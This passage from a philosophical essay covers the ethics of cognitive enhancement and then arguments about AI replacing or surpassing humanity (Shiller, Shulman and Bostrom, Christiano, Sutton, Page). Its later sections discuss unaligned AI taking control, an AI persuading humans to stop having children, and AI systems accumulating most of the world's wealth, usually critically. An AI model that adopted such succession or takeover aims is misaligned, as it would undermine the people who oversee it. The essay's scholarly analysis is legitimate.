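For enhancement, this puts much of the responsibility on employers and schools. Greely and colleagues note that both have a conflict of interest, since drugs that raise productivity and test scores benefit them. They would generally forbid employers, schools and governments to require enhancement, with exceptions for particular occupations where the gain in safety is large, such as surgery if a very safe drug helped surgeons save more patients. American soldiers already have to take medicines if ordered to.

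Douglas thinks a government might be tempted to go further and make an enhancement compulsory for everybody if it made workers much more productive. He observes that the belief that primary education raises productivity helped to make schooling compulsory. Few people now think that was unjust, so compulsion is not always wrong. But school attendance doesn't interfere with a child's body, as a drug would. A competent adult may refuse even a transfusion that would save his life, so it would be odd to make him take a drug for the sake of economic growth.

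### Shut out of cooperation

In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009) imagine that most people acquire enhancements that let them communicate and coordinate in new and extremely productive ways. Anyone without these enhancements could take little or no part in society's most important work, and so would become one of "the newly disabled". American law requires public buildings to have wheelchair ramps, and treats this as a right, not charity. Buchanan and colleagues infer that excluding people because they lack an enhancement would also be a matter of justice. The excluded could object even if they weren't poor, just as a woman who uses a wheelchair may live comfortably and still rightly complain that she can't get into the courthouse.

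A comparison with children suggests the opposite conclusion. Adults run political institutions that are too complex for children and some adults with cognitive disabilities to take part in effectively, and they do not let children vote. Most people think this is permissible. Douglas reports the argument that beings capable of much more sophisticated coordination might likewise be entitled to replace human institutions with ones that humans couldn't follow.

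But children grow up, so nearly everyone is excluded for only some years, whereas unenhanced adults would lose a say they already had and be excluded for life. Adults with severe cognitive disabilities are a closer parallel, since many of them never gain a say. But their exclusion is the hardest part of present practice to defend, and it would be rash to use it to justify a much larger one.

Whether exclusion wrongs the unenhanced depends on what they are excluded from and how hard it would be to include them. An orchestra may raise its standards until weaker players have to leave, but a court may not adopt a procedure so intricate that the defendant can't find out what he is accused of. If laws bind the unenhanced, they have a claim to know what the laws require and to have a say in them. Even those who couldn't draft a pensions bill can report that their pensions have stopped arriving.

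Work is a harder case. Enhanced engineers might design a bridge in an afternoon by exchanging ideas that nobody else can follow, but need a month if they included an unenhanced colleague. That is a much greater burden than adding a ramp to a courthouse. The colleague probably has no claim to stay on the team if including her delays the work that much, though she may have a claim to other work or to a share of what the enhanced produce.

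### Shared benefits and natural inequality

Buchanan thought that critics exaggerated how far enhancement sets people against one another. Douglas reports that Buchanan expected many enhancements to raise productivity, as education and information technology had, and so to benefit people who never used them. Prices would fall, science would speed up, and humanity would cope better with pandemics and climate change. *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, which Buchanan wrote with colleagues, adds that some cognitive drugs help the least able most, much as cheap calculators help people who are bad at arithmetic. His *Cognitive Enhancement and Education* (2011) argues that such enhancements raise no new problem of distributive justice, because every useful innovation can make unjust inequalities worse or better.

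These benefits answer a complaint about poverty better than one about exclusion, because cheaper goods do not give anyone access to the courts. The benefits may also miss the people enhancement harms. If a translator's enhanced rivals halve the price of translation, she saves a little on books but loses her living. The evidence that drugs help the least able most comes from modest enhancements, so it gives little indication of who would gain from radical ones.

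In *Enhancing Equality*, Savulescu objects to treating the present distribution of abilities as a fair starting point. He points out that nobody earns the genes they are born with, and that low ability can greatly restrict a person's life. In an American survey from the early 1990s, 22 per cent of adults could not reliably manage tasks harder than finding the expiry date on a driving licence or adding up a bank deposit slip. Iodine deficiency in pregnancy lowers a child's IQ by 10 to 15 points, and adding iodine to salt to prevent this costs only two or three cents per person a year. Savulescu thinks justice requires giving as many people as possible a decent chance of a decent life, which he calls a "fair go", and that enhancement could help.

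This is a strong reply to anyone who would forbid all enhancement in the name of equality, since it is hard to see how leaving a child short of iodine is egalitarian. But it supports enhancing people who are badly off, and doesn't show that people who already have a fair go may leave everyone else behind. It is also difficult to say where the line for a fair go lies. Savulescu takes it from the US Department of Education, which asks what level of literacy people need for "competing successfully in a global economy". That level depends on the abilities of the competitors, so if radical enhancement became common, every unenhanced person might fall below the line without having lost any ability.

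Savulescu also answers the fear that enhancement would undermine equal treatment. In his example, a caterer who has to divide a birthday cake equally among ten children should still cut ten equal slices even if one child has already eaten or been hypnotised to dislike cake. Likewise, changing some people's abilities doesn't change what everybody is owed. He regards the prediction that enhanced people would treat others worse in practice as speculation without robust evidence.

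He is right that nobody has shown it, but the analogy is a little too reassuring because an impartial adult cuts the cake. In *Divided Humanity*, some of the children, who stand for the enhanced, would cut it.

### Whether the harms settle the matter

Fukuyama, Kass and Sandel all argued against enhancement without weighing their objections against its benefits. Buchanan took them to believe that the reasons against enhancement are so obviously decisive that no weighing is needed. He rejected this position, which he called the conclusive reasons view. He wanted governments to give people considerable freedom to develop and use enhancements, to fund research, and to encourage debate about regulation.

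Douglas thought the view deserved a better defence. Critics usually complained that enhancement was unnatural or expressed a desire for mastery, but neither complaint identifies a harm to anybody else. Liberals generally hold that a voluntary practice is legitimate unless it harms others. The five harms do fall on other people, so they make a stronger case. But enhancement would also bring benefits, so the harms can be conclusive only if something makes it unnecessary to weigh them against those benefits.

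One candidate is the precautionary principle, which first became popular in environmental policy. Douglas distinguishes four versions.

1. Uncertainty about a risk is no excuse for ignoring it.
2. People who want to do something risky bear the burden of proof.
3. If a policy carries a serious risk, nobody should adopt it, whatever its expected benefits.
4. Risks count for more than benefits.

The first two principles concern how to assess risks and benefits, not what to do after assessing them. Agar's precautionary principle belongs with the second. Only the third, the strong principle, would make weighing risks against benefits unnecessary, and it fails for a reason that Neil Manson and Cass Sunstein had given in different forms. For example, a patient has a swollen artery in her brain, and either surgery or leaving the artery alone might kill her. If her doctors apply the principle only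 to surgery, it forbids the operation even when waiting is more dangerous. If they apply it to both options, it forbids both and gives them no way to choose.

One could limit the principle to cases where at least one option is free of serious risk, but Douglas doubts that enhancement is such a case. Rejecting enhancement might leave humanity unable to solve problems such as climate change in time, and might lead people to enhance themselves secretly and without safeguards. The fourth version avoids the contradiction, but it gives the benefits some weight, so someone must still weigh them against the harms. It also needs a clear distinction between suffering a harm and missing a benefit, and a patient who dies for lack of a cure that an enhanced researcher would have found seems to do both.

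A second way to avoid weighing the harms of enhancement against its benefits is to claim that the harms are injustices, the benefits are mere gains, and justice comes first. Douglas replies that justice can also favor enhancement. He imagines a minority who were kept out of school as children by a racist government and are now at a disadvantage in the job market. Intensive teaching alone is not enough to help them catch up, so a later government also offers them a drug that improves learning. If the teaching helps to correct the injustice, so does the drug. Enhancement might also prevent injustice. In an Israeli study, judges were more likely to make strict parole decisions the longer it had been since their last food break. If hunger can affect how a judge treats a prisoner, perhaps a drug could make judges fairer.

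The remaining objection is that enhancement would do more harm than good, or cause more injustice than it prevented. Douglas considers this the most promising argument against enhancement and accepts that it might be correct. But it isn't obviously correct, because schools, telephones and the internet also enhance what people can do, and it would be contentious to say that they have done more harm than good.

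On Douglas's conclusion, the five harms are still real reasons against enhancement, and a reason that is not decisive against enhancement in general may be decisive against a particular enhancement. Douglas himself says that governments could permit most enhancements and prohibit the harmful ones. A pill that suppresses altruism would be a good candidate for prohibition.

### What would answer the complaint

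Making enhancement free for everyone helps people who couldn't afford it, but not people who refuse it. Greely and colleagues suggest giving every exam candidate enhancing drugs free of charge, as some schools lend all their students computers in exam week. They admit that this could increase the pressure on people who don't want the drugs. In the illustration, free access moves everybody from the second row to the third. It gives 100 people their chance back, but an applicant who still refuses the drug has no chance and can no longer blame the price.

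*Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* proposes a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which would look for inventions that were spreading too slowly to people who needed them. It would warn the patent owner privately, then publicly. As a last resort, it could authorise other firms in a particular country to make the product for one to ten years, and would pay the owner a fair price below what a monopolist could charge. Buchanan and colleagues prefer this to prohibition because nobody can reliably predict an innovation's effects on justice, and research banned in one country tends to move to another.

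Cheap copies would help most when the enhancement is a drug that adults can start taking at any time. Someone whose parents could not afford a genetic change before she was born gains nothing when the price falls twenty years later.

Compensation is a better remedy for lost income than for exclusion from public life. Taxes on the enhanced could replace the translator's income, and that might fully answer her objection if she had translated only for the money. But if a town sent the woman in the wheelchair a monthly cheque instead of building a ramp, it would be treating her right to enter the courthouse as something it could buy.

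People who want to stay as they are need some protection for living that way. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, compares them to the Amish, who shun much modern technology. Brennan defends reaching radical enhancement through a long series of moderate steps, perhaps one per generation, with a democratic decision before each. People who refused earlier steps could later ask to catch up. Catching up would be a sudden, radical change that might destroy their old identity, so Brennan would require a full assessment and informed consent, as some countries do for voluntary euthanasia.

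The right to catch up matters most for the refusers' children, who never chose to be left behind. It helps the refusers only if their lives are bearable while they wait. They would need work, doctors they could understand and a vote that still counted, and the enhanced majority would have to provide some of this for as long as anyone wanted it. This would demand a lot of the majority, but less than forbidding them to enhance themselves.

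### Mathematicians outpaced by AI

Radical enhancement remains hypothetical, but some people already work alongside AI that outperforms them. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October 2026. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. According to Aaj Tak's Hindi news report on the survey, *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, 9 per cent said their chance had risen, about 76 per cent expected permanent posts to become harder to get, and about the same share felt less motivated to do research.

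People heard about the survey through colleagues and word of mouth, and Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating it as rigorous. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems, so opinions may have changed since.

Some of what respondents describe is merely unwelcome. If an AI system solves a student's problem first, the student has no more grounds for complaint than if a rival professor had done so. One respondent, who had only ever wanted to know the answers, did not mind how they arrived, and others reported faster and stronger work.

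Other answers resemble the contest for 20 posts. One student would strongly prefer never to use AI for mathematics but feels pressure to, because colleagues use it to work faster. This student would strictly obey a field-wide agreement on its use if one existed. Another avoids AI to learn to solve problems unaided, and sees students who use it publish more. Members of one laboratory had agreed to tackle a problem in the traditional way. They described it to a visiting graduate student, who then privately sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. The visitor had not forced anyone to do anything, but the group no longer had an open problem to work on.

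Some respondents also complained about fairness. Among those with AI subscriptions, 62 per cent paid at least partly out of their own pockets. One respondent feared that unchanged hiring criteria would turn the job market into a class struggle between people who could afford the most powerful models and people who couldn't, which is the same problem as the calculator in the maths test. Another wanted authors to be able to make their papers free to read without agreeing to let companies train AI on them. Authors whose papers are used for training have an objection that the baker lacks, because their rival is using their own work.

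Agar had predicted that unenhanced scientists would come to accept results they could not understand, and would find this deeply dissatisfying. One respondent's project stalled for weeks because it depended on an AI-generated paper that none of its human authors could explain clearly. Another compared a proof supplied by AI to a bridge between two peaks, which someone can cross, trusting every plank, without ever touching the rock in the valley below.

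How much this matters depends on what mathematics is for. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman said that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. Many of the other mathematicians interviewed were more optimistic, at least about the near future, and argued that solving open problems was only one of the subject's goals. People can go on understanding and teaching mathematics after machines have proved the theorems, but it is unclear whether universities will pay them to do so, which worried many of the students.

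The remedies and their limits are familiar. Free access to the best models would remove the class struggle but not the pressure on students who want to work without them. As for compensation, VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged a total of $15 million to a fund for mathematicians. At $40,000 a year, that would pay for 375 years of postdoctoral work, or less than a year and a half for each person who answered the survey. A field-wide agreement could protect students who want to work unaided by changing what hiring committees count and what colleagues may do with one another's unfinished problems. But VietNamNet notes that OpenAI does not have to follow rules that mathematicians make.

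## 2013 to 2022: replacement without killing, and minds with stronger claims

The mathematicians who answered the survey could say what they had lost to AI. In *Childless Succession*, where humans stop having children, it is harder to find anyone who could complain. Moravec and Minsky had accepted machine heirs because they thought of them as family. Years before a public movement for AI succession formed, a philosopher gave a different reason to accept replacement by machines, that they would have better lives.

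### Shiller's argument

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), calls his case simple and speculative. It has six steps.

1. Humans will be able to make artificial minds with every morally important quality that natural minds have, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the defects that evolution gave humans, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. Artificial beings could therefore live much better lives.
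3. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would do more good supporting artificial beings than supporting humans.
4. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. Humanity could die out at a low cost to the people alive at the time.
6. Therefore, once such beings are possible, people should arrange for humanity to die out and leave its resources to them.

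Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would not have to be lonely, because they would have artificial offspring for company. He claims only that stepping aside would be the "good and decent" thing to do, not that anyone has a duty to take part. He accepts that people may have a right to have ordinary children and that humanity might do nothing wrong by carrying on.

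Shiller takes the first two steps for granted. Someone could reject the first by denying that machines can be conscious, or that anyone could ever know whether they were. He thinks this objection is reasonable, but warns that it is precarious for people who find the conclusion repellent, because better science might refute it.

Most of his argument concerns the fourth step. He starts from the widely accepted view that it is wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small benefit now. Suppose a government burns cheap coal and people a century later suffer floods as a result. Cheap energy also changed where their ancestors worked and whom they married, so hardly any of the flood victims would have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. Shiller infers that people have reason to care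 how well future generations live, whoever they turn out to be.

He then argues that anyone who condemns lowering future well-being must also recommend raising it. If different people will exist under each policy, "lowering" can only mean choosing the worse of two futures, so avoiding it means choosing the better one. He adds that most large policies do some harm in the distant future. If only harms counted, nearly all of them would be forbidden, including those that do far more good than harm.

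This is a good argument for giving future benefits some weight, but it is less clear that they should count as much as harms. A government that leaves future generations decent lives when it could have left them splendid ones seems less guilty than one that leaves them flooded homes. Perhaps each generation only has to leave the next one enough for a decent life. On that view, people who keep having human children have met their obligations, even if artificial children would have been happier.

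Shiller replies to three other objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection give life depth. He answers that designers could build in as much imperfection as is good for a being, and that humans are unlikely to have hit on the right amount by luck. This resembles the reasoning behind the reversal test. The second objection is that it would be better to improve humans. He says that starting afresh is probably easier than repairing a body that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller thinks artificial beings could be more varied than humans, and suggests that people could keep a token number of humans in small communities if the species itself has value.

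### Complaints and better worlds

People can call an outcome bad on victim-based or impersonal grounds. An outcome is bad on victim-based grounds if it harms or wrongs someone. It can be worse than another on impersonal grounds, which concern the outcome as a whole, even if nobody would have been better off in the other. The coal policy is easy to condemn on impersonal grounds, but it is hard to identify anyone it harms or wrongs.

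A legitimate objection, understood as a complaint, needs somebody who can make it. The humans who would have been born if humanity had continued are poor candidates. A couple who stop at two children do not wrong a third child, because there is no third child. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns pointed out in 2017 that, under Scanlon's contractualism, this means nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed humanity to die out without any involuntary bad effects on the people alive. Such an extinction would therefore not be wrong.

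A strict requirement that every wrong have a victim would weaken Shiller's case more than his opponents', although it seems to help him. If people wrong no one by not creating future humans, they also wrong no one by not creating happy machines. His reason for replacement is therefore the impersonal one that a world full of artificial beings would be better.

Shiller can't then dismiss people who mourn humanity by saying that its end has no victim. They can reply that a world without humans would be worse in one respect, even if it contained more well-being. Shiller would say that this is a bias like favouring one's own sex or race. But Cohen's preference for keeping valuable things that already exist also covers buildings and statues, so it isn't a preference for one's own group. Shiller asks what humans have that couldn't be replaced, but Cohen's kind of attachment doesn't require them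 to have any irreplaceable quality.

### What the last generation would lose

Samuel Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) gives a reason to doubt the fifth step even if the last humans keep their homes, health and company. These lectures became part of his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*. By "afterlife" he means the lives other people go on living after one's own death.

Scheffler asks his listeners to imagine that they will live a normal span, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be appalled. Few would be indifferent because they would already be dead, or would try to work out whether the asteroid would end more joy than suffering. Most would also find that much of what they had been doing no longer seemed worth the effort. A cancer researcher, for example, may not be discouraged by the thought that a cure won't come in her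 lifetime, but she might be if nobody were going to be alive to use it.

Some of the horror comes from the thought of friends and children dying young. To set aside early deaths, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can still live to old age, yet people in the novel grow listless and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but he finds it plausible that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

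If the conjecture is true, people are less selfish than they suppose. Everyone alive today will be dead fairly soon, and no government treats this as an emergency. But the news that no more people would be born would be a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the future birth of strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin, consisting of a novel and Scheffler's sense of how he and others would react. He considers the objection that the shock would come only from disappointed expectations, so people who had always known they were the last generation might mind no more than people now mind being mortal. He finds this hard to believe. Growing up with that knowledge does seem unlikely to make cancer research worthwhile, though it might lead people to choose other work.

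If Scheffler is right, the last generation would have a complaint on its own behalf, not on behalf of the unborn. Its members' work and traditions would lose much of their point while they were still alive, and a contractualist can count that as a burden. Like the objection from attachment to humanity, this complaint has more force against a planned programme of replacement than against people's separate decisions not to have children.

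A gradual programme, lasting perhaps 150 years, complicates this. The people born in its last decades lose most, but a woman born then would probably not have existed without the programme, since it affected which couples met and when they had children. If her life is worth living, she cannot easily say that the programme made her worse off. The people alive when it began can say so, but their projects suffer least because humanity will outlast them by a century. The woman could still object to the attitude of the planners who decided that her kind should end, since a complaint need not be about lost well-being.

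John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such offspring could make people's lives more meaningful, partly by providing a collective afterlife of human-like lives. Successors might therefore give the last humans an afterlife they would otherwise lack. How much comfort this gave them would depend on their projects. A cure for human cancer is useless once no human bodies remain. A novelist may not care whether her future readers are artificial if her books move them. Someone who loves Welsh would take little comfort from machines that stored recordings of it, but might take a good deal from machines that argued and joked in it.

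Scheffler observes that people find it easier to face death if they can picture the future as a party they had to leave early rather than a gathering of strangers. His argument implies that the last humans have a strong complaint if nobody follows them or if their successors care about nothing that humans cared about, and a weaker one if the successors continue much of what those humans were doing.

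### Minds that gain more from each resource

Shiller's artificial beings have no claims until someone creates them, but they may then have very strong ones. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020, published as a book chapter in 2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom describe two kinds of being whose claims could outweigh those of humans. A "super-beneficiary" gets far more well-being than a human does from the same resources. A "super-patient" has a higher moral status than a human, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger. Shulman and Bostrom focus on super-beneficiaries because the case for them doesn't depend on whether any moral status is higher than a person's.

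The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gained more from every sacrifice than its victims lost. Most readers have treated this as a fantasy. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds might come close to being one. Some involve efficiency. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind on faster hardware might also live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

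Other ways depend on what makes a life go well. If it is pleasure, engineers might build minds capable of much greater pleasure than humans. Especially intense pain had an evolutionary advantage, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing during a few moments in a fire, while no single meal can improve those chances nearly as much. Engineers could make joy as intense as the worst pain. If it is satisfied preferences, they could build a mind whose strongest preference is trivially satisfied, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Many people would deny that satisfying such a preference makes for a good life, but digital minds might also surpass humans in friendship, knowledge and achievement.

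Digital minds could also copy themselves in moments, which might undermine a welfare system. In an invented example, a country of 1,000 humans spends $20 million a year on a basic income. Each person gets $20,000 and needs at least $10,000 to survive. Then 99,000 digital minds arrive, each of which can live on $50. If everybody receives an equal share, the payment falls to $200, so the digital minds prosper and any human who depends on the payment starves. If the country instead uses the money to keep as many humans and digital minds alive as possible, humans get nothing, because there is always another copy that can be supported for less. In a democracy the digital minds would also have 99 per cent of the votes.

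The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the ability to multiply lets digital minds outweigh humans only as a group. The difference matters to contractualists, who do not add complaints together. On their view, a human facing starvation has a stronger complaint than any one of a million digital minds that would each lose an hour of pleasure. But a single digital mind that would lose ten thousand happy years might have a stronger complaint than the human.

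### The cost of a small share

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources. They give the two percentages for policy C, and the other ratings follow from their assumptions.

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | Value to a total utilitarian | Value from an ordinary human point of view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 0% | very low | the best |
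| B | 0% | 100% | the best | disastrous |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | about 99.99% of B | perhaps 90% or more of A |

A total utilitarian wants the greatest possible sum of well-being. For super-beneficiaries, that sum rises roughly in proportion to the resources they get, so giving humans one ten-thousandth of the resources, as C does, loses about one ten-thousandth of the value. Humans soon run out of ways to turn more wealth into better lives. If digital minds made the world a million times richer than it is today, humans under C would still have a hundred times as much as humanity has now.

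The 90 per cent figure is more doubtful. If every tenfold increase in wealth improved people's lives by the same amount, humans would get two such improvements under C and six under A, so C would deliver only a third of the possible gain over the present. That fraction would be higher if each further tenfold increase helped people less than the one before. In either case, C is far better for humans than B, which would leave them with nothing.

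C also undermines Shiller's third step. Limited resources are a reason for humans to use less, but they are a reason for humanity to disappear only if the last small share of resources is worth more than everything humans would do with it. Shiller comes close to accepting C when he suggests small human communities. The choice would then be between *Childless Succession* and a version of *Surpassed* in which humans are few or live on a tiny fraction of the world's wealth.

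### Who would protect the share

If all the world's resources could support a trillion digital minds, even the small share kept for humans could support a hundred million of them. A strict total utilitarian who had agreed to C beforehand would therefore want to break the agreement once the minds existed. Shulman and Bostrom accept that simple utilitarianism, assuming everyone complied with it, would require people to hand over everything and let humanity perish if humans were no longer useful.

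Other moral theories protect humans better, though several do so only for a time. On a person-affecting view, morality concerns the welfare of existing people rather than the creation of new happy ones. Nobody would have a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there would be a duty not to create them if they would harm people who already exist. But this protection ends once the first digital mind exists, because it then counts like any other existing being. A strict version also implies that people have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations. Most people would prefer a milder version that gives existing people some extra weight.

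Theories that base morality on bargaining would give humans a large share while they were powerful, and little once they had nothing to bargain with. Property rights would protect humans for longer. Many people think that giving away one's own house is generous but not required, and that taking someone else's is wrong even if the taker would enjoy it more. But property rights would not protect humans who owned nothing and depended on a basic income, and a digital majority could vote to change property law.

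Partiality toward humans could also justify reserving a share for them, much as most states spend far more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to defend racial oppression. They add that if belonging to a community is what counts, a digital assistant who has worked with a family for years may have a better claim than a human stranger overseas.

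They rely more on uncertainty. Nobody knows which of these theories is right, and C does well on most of them, so agreeing to it is sensible before anyone knows who will hold power. To check whether its terms are fair to digital minds, they ask whether people would accept the same terms for humans. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit births or require parents to show that they could support their children. If people could copy themselves before an election, each person might have to share one vote with the copies. Similar limits on digital minds need not be prejudiced.

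The agreement would also have to last after humans became weak. One proposal is to build most digital minds so that they want to uphold it. Habermas would object to designing someone's desires in advance, but Shulman and Bostrom answer that the makers of a digital mind have to give it some preferences, whereas parents can leave their child's genes to chance. That reply is fair, but if engineers build a mind to approve of an arrangement, its approval is not evidence that the arrangement is just. C has to be fair for other reasons, and it is much more likely to be fair than Moravec's plan to build superior machines that enjoyed having no vote.

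### When a successor would be good enough

Shiller assumed that people could build successors to their own specifications. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how to judge successors that people had failed to design properly. He called an AI aligned if it tries to do what its makers want. Unaligned AIs have aims of their own, but some of those aims might still lead to a future that humans would have reason to welcome.

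Christiano counted an unaligned AI as a good successor if handing it control of the world would be better than accepting a 90 per cent chance of building an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing and the future with an aligned AI is worth 100, the successor's future must be worth more than 90. He tentatively guessed that, on average, unaligned AI would recover about a quarter of the value that people lost by failing to align it. He thought further reflection might lower this estimate to nothing or raise it above 90 per cent.

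Christiano also separated two claims that sympathetic people are likely to confuse: that an AI deserves kindness because it can suffer, and that what it wants is worth bringing about. The first could be true without being a reason to put the AI in charge. He suspected that people who are happy to let AI do whatever it likes are picturing it as a child. He thought it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies and maximising something like profit. Companies could also train AI to seem lovable, which would make the mistake easier to make.

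Christiano thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In one deliberately far-fetched example, people simulate the evolution of an intelligent species on a computer and then hand it the real world. Its members would have acquired their values much as humans did, so a human who chose the handover over a serious risk of extinction would be treating them as she would want aliens to treat her. Even so, he strongly preferred aligned AI because it would let people keep thinking about what sort of future they wanted, while a handover might be irreversible.

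Later writers disagree about how much to demand of AI successors. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that pessimists are relying on a stereotype, the AI that turns the universe into paperclips. Forethought, a research group, published an argument that if people do hand over control, they should choose AIs that reflect carefully on what is best and act on their conclusions, even where these depart from current practice. On this view, the dangers include AIs that fix today's moral beliefs in place forever and AIs that simply pursue profit. Choosing reflective AIs would avoid preserving our mistakes, but people would have to trust the AIs' reasoning where they could not agree with it.

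Christiano mostly asked what successors would do with the rest of the universe, and set aside what would happen to people on earth. So an AI might fill distant galaxies with wonderful lives and still give humans good reason to complain about how it treated them.

### Three views of painless extinction

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres distinguished the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct, and divided views about human extinction into three groups on that basis. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is, for instance because people suffer or die early. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity afterwards can be bad as well. Pro-extinctionists think humanity's absence would be better than its continued existence, though most condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

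Torres, who leans towards an equivalence view, imagines a superintelligent AI persuading everyone to stop having children. If it uses honest arguments and nobody suffers, people who hold such views have nothing to object to. They could object if the AI deceived or pressured people, or if the last generation despaired as Scheffler predicts.

People who hold further-loss views need not condemn the extinction in *Childless Succession*, because successors take humanity's place. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", but he was thinking of a world left empty. Someone whose concern is total well-being will see no loss if the successors flourish, and may see an enormous gain. Some writers even define "humanity" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not, so by their definition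 humanity has not died out. Torres points out that two people can therefore agree that humanity must not go extinct while one of them works to replace the species the other wants to save.

So a further-loss view condemns replacement by flourishing minds only if it values something those minds could not carry on. Cohen's attachment to existing humans is one example, but people who share it would need to say whom the replacement wronged or which duty it broke to show that it was wrong and not merely regrettable. If the successors felt nothing and valued nothing, many more people would see the replacement as a disaster. A total utilitarian would then agree with Cohen, because all the well-being would be gone.

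Shiller cites David Benatar, a pro-extinctionist, on how badly human lives go. Benatar would accept humanity ending because people freely stopped having children, but his reasoning implies that there is no need to create the successors either. He holds that the absence of pain is good, while the absence of pleasure is not bad if nobody exists to miss it.

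## 2015 to 2026: the case for handing the future to AI

Shiller and Benatar wrote mainly for other philosophers. Over the same years, some people who funded or carried out AI research also came to think that machines should inherit the future. They held this view for reasons mostly similar to Moravec's, but had far more money and computing power to act on it.

### Page and Musk

At his 44th birthday party in the summer of 2015, Elon Musk argued about AI with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. The physicist Max Tegmark gives an eyewitness account in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page saw digital life as the next step in cosmic evolution and wanted people to welcome it. He accused Musk of being a "specieist", someone who treats certain life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon instead of carbon. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes Musk's answer, which began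 "Well, yes, I am pro-human".

Musk told the story again in April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Eva Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that he told the jury OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist. Musk had an interest in this version, since he wanted the jury to believe he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity, but Tegmark had described the insult nine years earlier.

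Page's charge would be fair against someone who mistreated a digital person for being made of silicon. But Musk was afraid that machines would destroy humanity, and people can fear that without thinking machines inferior, just as a woman can refuse to let an armed stranger into her house without being prejudiced against strangers. Page reportedly also predicted that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and that the best would win. If "best" only means best at winning, his prediction offers no comfort to those who lose.

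### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, and has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Tegmark recalls him passionately defending views like Page's at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. In a talk recorded for a Shanghai conference in 2023, Sutton told people to prepare for succession to AI but not to fear it. He explained his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

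1. No government or organisation can act for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.
5. Therefore, succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

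Patel accepted all of this. The first premise is true, but countries sometimes hold back without a world government. The United Nations never agreed on a binding treaty against human cloning, yet nearly thirty years after Dolly the sheep, nobody is known to have produced a cloned child. But cloning offers no military or commercial advantage comparable to AI's, so the precedent is only mildly encouraging.

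The fourth premise is less secure. Among humans, intelligence and power are only loosely connected, and few heads of government are the cleverest people in their countries. Sutton could reply that successors would exceed humans in intelligence by much more than humans exceed one another. They would not need force to gain power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems own 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and that their wealth grows by 10 per cent a year while human wealth grows by 2 per cent. After *t* years, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth is (1/99) × (1.10/1.02)^*t*. The two are equal after about 61 years, and after another 61 the AI systems own 99 per cent.

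In this example, humans end up about eleven times as rich as they started. They are in the *Surpassed* case and have not been replaced. So even if every premise is true, the argument supports only a forecast that humans will lose their leading place. The example also assumes that AI systems are allowed to own property and reinvest their profits, which people would have to permit or fail to prevent.

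### Inevitable, good and beyond complaint

Advocates of succession often fail to distinguish the claims that it is inevitable, that it is good, and that the people it displaces have no complaint. Around 1800, an English landowner who wanted to fence off a village common could have told the villagers that enclosure was inevitable, that it would increase the harvest, and that they therefore had nothing to complain about. He might have been right about the first two, but a cottager who lost the only pasture for her cow would still have had a complaint.

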